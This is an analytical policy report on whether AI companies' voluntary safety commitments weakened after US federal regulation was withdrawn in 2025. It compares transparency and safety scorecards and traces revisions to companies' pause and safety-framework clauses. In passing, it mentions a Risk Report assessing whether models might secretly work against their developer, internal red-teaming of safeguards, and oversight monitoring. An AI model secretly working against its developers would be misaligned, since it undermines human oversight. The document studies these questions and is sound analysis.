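Finding out whether developers cut their voluntary effort in 2025 requires measurements from before and after the federal retreat. Several groups have scored AI companies since 2023, nearly always based on what the companies publish, so the scores depend on how open a company is as well as how careful it is.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

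Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 signatories had kept their pledges to the Biden administration, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the pledge's wording, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

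A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence that it was doing what it had promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent according to the paper's abstract and 23 percent according to its results section. Giving the software company Palantir full marks instead of none accounts exactly for the difference. Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on watermarking and other ways of labelling AI-generated content, but many of them don't make audio or images and got those points automatically. The average for red-teaming was 35 percent.

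The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Within the July group, Inflection scored 37 percent and the other six averaged 74 percent. Those six are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They are big companies with highly capable models, so they probably had more safety work to report whenever they signed. The gap between the July and September groups is therefore weak evidence that the first group felt more pressure from the White House.

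Wang and colleagues counted evidence published up to 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Their scores therefore cover conduct at the end of a period of high regulatory threat, although the threat may have started to fall with the election. A single measurement can't show whether the threat caused that conduct. Some companies would have red-teamed their models without pledging to, and the pledges gave no way to identify them.

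Silence is also weak evidence of inaction here. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero on security. (Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail of such security could weaken it.)

The audit shows that signing was a poor guide to effort, as membership of Responsible Care was in the chemical industry. It also shows which promises companies could most easily demonstrate they were keeping. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. That is a little surprising if the companies were trying to head off regulation, since they most needed to convince officials. But a company can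 also reassure officials in private meetings that leave no public evidence.

### A promise that fell due after the threat had receded

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025, lists 20 organisations, including those that joined later.

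The French summit took place in February 2025, about three weeks after the revocation. The original signatories had therefore made their promise when the threat of federal regulation was high and had to keep it when the threat was much lower. This change is the closest thing to a planned test of the core prediction.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-testing non-profit METR, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the summit. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counted eight companies that had not honoured the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. Two of the eight had published related documents: IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

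On METR's list, nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did. This isn't what the core prediction would suggest, because the American companies had the most to gain from the change in Washington and so had the best reason to let the promise lapse.

Several explanations of this result are consistent with the theory. The American companies include most of those with the strongest models, which also had the most to fear from regulation in Europe and California. They had probably written much of the text before January, so abandoning it then would have saved little work. Breaking a dated public promise to two governments is also embarrassing, regardless of who is president. The result does count against a simple version of the theory, in which fear of federal rules was the main reason these companies kept their promises.

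Publishing a framework was also the easy part of the promise. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories had not fully kept it. The group's press release, reposted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta and xAI among them, although both are on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

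*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores. In many of the frameworks, companies say only that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

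This looks like the pattern in Segerson and Miceli's model, where a firm under a weaker threat keeps the effort that costs least and drops the effort that costs more. But most of the companies had no framework before 2025, so there is no earlier version to show that they ever planned anything stronger. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions, often without explaining why, which is better evidence of a decline than a low score.

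The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for a group of more than 30 governments and international bodies, counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025 and describes this as an expansion of the industry's commitments. By this measure, voluntary effort grew in the year that the threat of federal regulation fell, although companies probably made some of the later updates to prepare for the Californian and European rules.

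### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running scorecard that uses a fixed scale. Its researchers, mostly at American universities, give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, from the sources of the training data to the results of risk tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House audit, so the two projects use similar standards for what counts as evidence.

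| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

Scores rose while the Biden administration was threatening rules and fell after Trump dropped them, which appears to fit the core prediction. But the index changed in three ways between 2024 and 2025, and each change affects the comparison.

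Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, which pulled the overall figure down. The average for the eight companies in the table with scores for both years fell from 53 to 47, a drop of six points compared with 17 overall. That drop was smaller in large part because IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, improved greatly. The five American companies in the table that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all lost points, and their average fell from 50 to 38.

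The questions also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 had been reworked, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same document in both years could lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn. A developer that rents computing power can now get a point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

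The third change concerns who collected the information. In 2023 the researchers looked for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the process, which probably explains much of the rise in scores that year. In 2025 only seven companies wrote reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Those six scored about half as much on average, partly because outsiders cannot find facts that a company has never published.

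Mistral's 37-point fall illustrates how these changes combine. The French company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its main model had also changed, from one whose weights anyone could download to one whose weights are private. Because Mistral isn't American, the federal retreat is an unlikely reason for its fall.

Meta's fall of 29 points is harder to explain away. Meta wrote its own report in both years, and lost points on how it built its model, the model itself and how people use it. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025.

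Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 even on the nine indicators that had not changed, so changes to the questions do not explain those declines. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many.

So some of the decline was real, but these examples have little to do with safety, and the companies had commercial reasons for withholding the information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told them that figures on its computing could reveal trade secrets. Some companies disclosed more about safety. OpenAI got none of the available points for training compute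 but 80 percent of those for safeguards built into the model, as did Anthropic. Meta and xAI got none of the points for safeguards.

Comparing 2025 with 2023 avoids the 2024 edition, in which companies volunteered the most. The five American developers averaged 38 in October 2023, the month Biden signed the executive order, and 38 again in 2025. Over that period, Meta lost 23 points and OpenAI 13, while Anthropic gained 10 and Amazon 27. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 test was harder and four of the five companies had by then started writing their own reports. But it doesn't suggest that the group as a whole had become more secretive since 2023, when the threat of federal regulation was near its height.

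### Missing and late safety reports

When a scorecard's questions change, it is hard to tell from the scores whether a company has stopped doing something. It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. Developers usually publish a model card or system card when they release a major model, describing the model and the results of its safety tests. Several of these cards were late or missing in 2025.

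Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, well before it published the model card and technical report. According to Stanford University's summary, the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's answer depends on an ambiguity in the White House pledge, which required reports only on models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" meant July 2023, the pledge covered any model that outperformed the original GPT-4. If it meant the day of release, a developer could release many capable models without a report, as long as each was slightly behind the best one available. A company had a good reason to choose the stricter reading while a government was preparing rules on the same subject,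 but that reason was much weaker after January 2025.

These lapses all came within a few months of the revocation, which is consistent with the core prediction, but competition explains the timing equally well. Developers were releasing models quickly that spring, and a safety report is easy to postpone when a rival has just launched something better. A late report also doesn't show that testing was late. Google may have finished its tests before the release and been slow to write them up, in which case the delay deprived the public of information but didn't make the model less safe.

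In 2025, developers also took on safety work that cost more than a report. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because testing before release couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards cost money to build, and they annoy legitimate users when they block harmless questions. The timing suggests that regulatory threat was not the main motive. The companies' own test results are a more likely reason, since the models had become more capable.

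Later practice was uneven. In Wan and colleagues' 2025 scores, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. By mid-2026, reviewers for another scorecard, the AI Safety Index, credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) with documented testing and outside testers. They found Google's model cards less detailed than the other two companies' reports. OpenAI had disclosed that some external testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. By mid-2026, California law also applied to the largest developers, so their reporting was partly an effort to comply with it.

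### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published four editions of the AI Safety Index since December 2024. A panel of outside experts reads evidence the institute has collected and gives each company a grade from A+ to F in each of six areas. A company's overall grade is the average of these grades.

The two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are the most useful to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition come from the December 2025 edition.

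| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

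Of the eight companies with two grades, four saw their grade fall, one saw it rise and three kept the same grade. Two of the four whose grades fell, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and American federal policy affects them only indirectly.

Some of the changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI lost its C+ with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff. The panel had seven members, one of them new. If five members, including the new one, graded an area, and the new member graded one full grade lower than their predecessor, a company's mark would drop by 0.2 in that area and by about 0.03 overall. That is more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+. Reviewers could also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

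The two new indicators, both in the index's Current Harms section, cover military use and serious incidents involving a company's products. A company can therefore lose marks because people misused its product or because it signed a defence contract, even if it has not reduced its safety work. xAI received an F in this section, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children. For the first time, xAI also did not return the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about the company.

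Earlier editions show the same difference between effort and results. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes small improvements in risk assessment in the December 2025 edition. Grades for current harms fell considerably in that edition, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. Risk assessment covers the testing companies do, so it is much closer to voluntary safety effort than current harms are, and it improved during the first year of the federal retreat.

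The panel's comments are more damaging than its grades. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pause commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework because the rest of the document was more detailed than its rivals', so an average grade can hide the loss of the promise that would have been hardest for a company to keep.

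Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. These views may make all the grades harsher, but they don't obviously explain why one company's grade rose while another's fell. Mistral objected that the index's method penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards. The index also isn't fully independent of the other scorecards. Its assessment of safety frameworks relies partly on evidence from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

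### Did effort follow the federal threat?

Biden's order required companies to report on training runs, model weights and red-team tests. Those duties roughly cover the practices that only the federal government had been likely to require. The reports were confidential, so the fairest test is whether companies became less willing to discuss the same subjects publicly.

Companies treated training runs, safety tests and the protection of model weights differently. They disclosed very little about training runs in 2025, and some withdrew figures they had given the year before. Google became less punctual in publishing reports on safety tests, and OpenAI and Meta stopped publishing them for some models, but reports continued elsewhere. Companies seem to have become more open about how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues found no public information on this from 11 of 16 companies at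 the end of 2024, whereas eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index met its standard. The companies and standards differ between the two studies, and Wan and colleagues say that their own requests prompted some of the new disclosures. Still, a company that welcomed the lack of federal attention could have declined to answer those requests.

The five American developers in the Transparency Index all lost points between 2024 and 2025, which would be consistent with a shared cause, but Amazon lost two points and Meta lost 29. Companies could react differently to the same threat of regulation, but a harder test would also lower everyone's score by different amounts. After 2025 the companies diverged further. Meta's grade on the AI Safety Index rose while xAI's fell, although both American companies faced the same federal policy.

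Wan and colleagues concluded from the wide range of scores that transparency depended mainly on the priority each company gave it, not on pressures affecting the whole industry. This goes a little too far, because a shared pressure can lower every score and still leave a wide range. But the range does mean that a company's own circumstances explain more of its score than the state of federal policy does.

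The 2024 Transparency Index appeared in May of that year, and companies prepared their next reports in May and June 2025. A company that dropped a disclosure between the two could have done so before the election, between the election and the revocation, or after the revocation. Meta made its decisions about Llama 4 in 2025, but there is no similar evidence of when most of the other disclosures were dropped.

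AI companies began to loosen at least one kind of restraint under Biden, before the federal retreat, when the threat of safety regulation was still high. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026. Nobody in Washington was threatening to ban military AI, so the regulatory theory doesn't predict that companies would keep their bans, and defence contracts gave them a reason not to.

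None of the scorecards yet tests whether developers' safety effort rises when the threat of regulation returns. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 edition on 3 June, so the grades can reflect little, if any, of developers' response to Trump's June order.

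## Changes in the companies' written safety policies

Companies date and number the versions of their safety frameworks, so it is fairly easy to compare a company's clauses from before January 2025 with its later ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful for this because it is the oldest and the company keeps a public log of its changes.

### Anthropic's pause commitment up to 2025

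Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put a safety level's safeguards in place in time, even for higher levels whose standards it hadn't yet written. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined the early levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

The promise also had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, which could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic would then urge the US government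 to regulate.

The second version took effect on 15 October 2024, three weeks before Trump's election, and loosened several other clauses too. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finding that it had finished its latest round three days late. Anthropic (2026) lists the delay among a few small lapses in the policy's first year. The company also replaced some exact testing methods with general requirements. But it strengthened the policy in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

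When Anthropic released its revised policy, Trump had already made a campaign promise to repeal Biden's order, and California's governor had vetoed a strict AI safety bill about two weeks earlier. But a company takes months to draft and approve such a policy, so Anthropic had probably decided on most of the changes before the veto and the election.

Anthropic's first revision after the federal retreat, on 31 March 2025, was also mixed. It added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to write the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. A revision on 14 May narrowed the security standard for the third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards,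 and that theft by a few employees would add little to it.

Anthropic put the third level's safeguards into use that same month, which means it relaxed a requirement just as that requirement was about to become binding. Its reasoning may be correct, but the timing has more to do with the cost of meeting the standard than with events in Washington.

### Other promises that changed in early 2025

Several other changes came soon after Trump revoked Biden's order. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website, which the Midas Project had noticed. Anthropic said that it remained committed to them, that other parts of the site still reflected its progress, and that it would add a section to make this clear. Nothing suggests that it stopped any safety work as a result.

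The removal is still some evidence about the regulatory threat, because a company has little reason to take down a page of promises it still wants officials to see. Anthropic may have thought a list of pledges to Biden would annoy the new administration, or it may just have been tidying its website, as it implied in its answer.

Google DeepMind changed its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it would pause development or release, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

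OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the first version, from December 2023, it could release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to "medium" or lower. The new version still required safeguards before the release of a highly capable model, but OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

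These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than it may sound. The clause is also close to one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, while Biden was president. OpenAI's main addition was a promise to tell the public when it used the clause.

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, so there is no earlier version to compare. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. But a model counted as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a condition that has much the same effect as a competitor clause, though it doesn't mention competitors. If a competitor's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would arguably not be unique, and the promise wouldn't apply.

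### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's largest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February, thirteen months after the revocation. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Several of the company's earlier promises are now industry recommendations.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
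|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training or release if the required safeguards aren't ready, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Promised for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Explain in writing how the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No requirement until models can double the pace of AI progress |
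| Public assessment of overall risk | Occasional reports on particular models or safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined at the higher levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific, dated and non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't. The commitment doesn't cover the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, or safeguards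 that Anthropic can't judge. This is probably the usual case in a close race between secretive companies.

The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments on model releases remain, because Anthropic promises good arguments and then decides for itself which arguments are good. Outsiders could indeed enforce little in the new policy, but that was also true of the old one, under which Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and could change the policy on its own.

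Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about the future. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so losing the promise to do so mattered less to them than it first seemed. They still think dropping it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators.

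This distinction between present practice and future promises matters for the core prediction. When version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had no fewer safeguards than before and had taken on new reporting work, so its current effort had, if anything, gone up. But it now promised less restraint in the future if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the two listed situations, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes as a clarification. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to disclose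 when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also lets Anthropic show the complete version to as few as 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

The July revision came after Trump's June order and did not restore the unconditional pause. But a month is too short to expect much of a response, and most of the revision's changes were technical.

### How the new promises have worked

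The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic has set in public but doesn't promise to meet, and Anthropic (2026) records the results up to 19 October. One goal was to build an internal system that would find more weaknesses in the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished this ahead of the January 2027 target. It compared the system with the outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of safeguards, and the system did at least as well as the best human attempt in all 24 combinations.

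Anthropic changed other goals as well. Ten days before the May deadline for the first phase of two ambitious security projects, it postponed the deadline to the end of September, saying it wanted to put the staff on more urgent security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the first phase, although it had not concentrated on the physical security that one project would need. It also dropped a goal on checking that its models follow their published principles, partly because one of the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

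This is a reasonable record for voluntary goals, and it is more than outsiders could learn about most companies. But Anthropic set the goals, moved the dates and judged the results itself. The Roadmap does not stop the company from training a more powerful model if it misses a goal.

Anthropic also kept its promise to publish Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as released ones, and includes a long argument about whether the models might secretly work against the company. METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

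On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what its current models had done.

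In October, Anthropic had thought it plausible that it would reach this threshold "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have finished most of its Roadmap goals by then. One of those goals was a system for monitoring all its important development work, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic had planned to have this system by the time it reached the threshold, but it announced that it had done so before the system's target date.

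Under the old policy, a similar finding would probably have required a pause. Williams and Freund note that the threshold in version 3.0 matched the way Anthropic had previously defined its highest level for AI research, and the old safeguards for that level were ones the company thought it couldn't build alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold twice and the old policy judged particular models, not expected progress. Still, the company dropped the unconditional promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it. (It did announce a delay later in November, which Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports as a six-week postponement of a model's release.)

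### Anthropic's three reasons

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it gave three reasons for the rewrite: it was hard to prove that a model had become dangerous, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the safeguards for the higher levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The first reason comes from Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

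Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution despite this uncertainty, but the uncertainty prevented it from persuading others to do the same. The company had originally planned to use the evidence it gained from reaching a threshold to convince governments and competitors to adopt the same protections, and ambiguous evidence convinces few people. The first reason is therefore closely tied to the second, because both explain why Anthropic no longer expected others to follow.

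The third reason doesn't depend directly on who is president. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Such protection would probably need help from government security agencies, and Biden's executive order hadn't provided that help. A law requiring the protection wouldn't make it technically possible, but it could make every developer wait until it was.

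In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says that a collective action problem drove the change. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The introduction doesn't mention the political climate. Anthropic gives that reason in the announcement, which more people would read.

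Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave politics an even smaller role. He described the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws and said that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He also argued that committing to pause alone had never been a good idea, because some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity and politicians would see it as a false alarm. In his account, Anthropic had nonetheless let people believe it had made such a commitment.

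Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's leaders had thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the old policy's next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have greatly harmed the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, but thought Anthropic hadn't made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

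Anthropic's public statements fit this description. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its newest model couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that capability threshold. After meeting the highest threshold no longer meant a pause, the company announced that it had met that one. It may have become more candid because candour now had less serious consequences, as Karnofsky predicted. But its models had also improved much by then, so it might have made the same announcement under the old policy.

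### Two ways in which politics could have mattered

Anthropic cited the lack of regulation as a political reason for weakening a promise, which seems to support the core prediction. But less regulation could lead a company to weaken a promise in two ways, and only one of them involves preemptive self-regulation.

A company might promise to pause so that legislators see no need for a law. If a law becomes less likely, the company no longer needs the promise and is glad to drop it. A company might also promise to pause because it expects a law to bind its competitors before the promise becomes expensive. It then drops the promise reluctantly when the chance of a law falls, because it might have to pause alone. This second case resembles the commitment device in Laufer and colleagues' model, where each company gains from a law because the law also binds the others.

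Anthropic's statements fit the second case better. The company says it hoped in 2023 that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, and that it could coordinate with governments on the safeguards it couldn't achieve alone. Karnofsky likewise described such policies as a way to try out rules that governments might later adopt. If political support turned out to be strong, legislators would start from the companies' practices as a minimum.

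Anthropic has also since asked for more regulation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. A company that had promised to pause only because it wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for it. However, Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to get stronger rules than its own argument calls for, and a company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass.

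If the second explanation is right, the prospect of regulation did support Anthropic's promise, but more because the company hoped for regulation than because it feared it. The promise would still weaken as regulation became less likely, consistent with the core prediction, but this would not be evidence that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation.

### Falling threat or rising cost

There are two main explanations for why companies weakened their safety promises in 2025 and 2026. One is that the federal government had stopped threatening to regulate them. The other is that competition had become fiercer and the promised safeguards were about to become expensive.

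The best evidence for the first explanation is the timing of the changes in early 2025. Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional in February, Anthropic's White House commitments disappeared from its website at about the same time, and OpenAI added its competitor clause in April. Karnofsky also began pushing for Anthropic's rewrite in February, but he had only started working there full-time in January, which explains that date at least as well as the revocation does. Google DeepMind had probably drafted its new framework before Trump took office.

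Three things favour the second explanation. Anthropic had already widened its escape clause in October 2024, when Biden was still president. The new clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI refer to what competitors do, and none makes a safeguard depend on whether a law is likely. And Anthropic weakened the promises that its models would soon have made expensive to keep, while keeping the safeguards it had already paid for.

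The last of these is less decisive than it looks, because both explanations predict that companies would drop the promise to pause first. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that a firm under a weaker threat will drop its most expensive commitments first, and a pause would cost an AI company more than almost anything else it has promised. California's law doesn't require a pause, so the strongest rule that might have forced one would have been federal.

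A hypothetical example shows how rising costs alone could have led a company to drop its promise to pause. Suppose that in 2023 a developer sees a 5 percent chance of having to pause within two years, and a pause would cost $2 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $100 million, so it is worth making if it reduces the expected cost of regulation by $1 billion. By 2026 the company is much larger and its models are much closer to the threshold for pausing, so a pause would cost $10 billion and the chance of one is 50 percent. The expected cost is now $5 billion, and the company would drop the promise even if the threat of regulation hadn't changed. For a weaker threat to explain the decision by itself, the benefit would have to fall from $1 billion to below $100 million.

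The real figures are unknown, but both the chance and the cost of a pause certainly rose greatly between 2023 and 2026. Rising cost is therefore probably the main reason companies weakened their pause commitments. The federal retreat made this easier, because companies had less reason to fear that breaking a promise would lead to regulation, and less hope that the law would hold their competitors back.

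Regulation itself might also have weakened the promises. California's law gives developers a reason to promise less in the frameworks it covers. Those shouldn't include Anthropic's separate voluntary policy, but version 3.0 of that policy appeared less than two months after the law took effect, and a company with lawyers reviewing all its safety promises might well become more cautious about them.

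### What a company's own explanation is worth

A company's documents are good evidence of what it promised and when, but much weaker evidence of why it changed its policies, because the company chooses which reasons to publish. A company whose supporters want more regulation has reason to blame politics, since that shifts responsibility to the government. Almost any company has reason to blame competitors, and outsiders can't easily check whether a rival would have gone ahead without safeguards.

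Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more weight. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be unable to achieve the safeguards it had promised. Karnofsky acknowledged that there was pressure to find that models were safe, and that Anthropic had helped make the pause sound more binding than it was. These admissions suggest that cost and competition contributed to the change. But Karnofsky was also defending a decision that many of the company's supporters disliked, which gave him a reason to present it as correcting a design flaw rather than breaking a promise.

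The prospectus deserves more weight because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. It is good evidence that Anthropic believed it had met the threshold, but it doesn't establish why the company had dropped the pause months earlier.

In November 2026, when the federal government was again taking an interest in advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei cited the technology's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and argued for slowing down instead. If the political climate had been the main obstacle to a pause, he would probably have become more favourable to one as the climate changed, so his statement is weak evidence that it was not.

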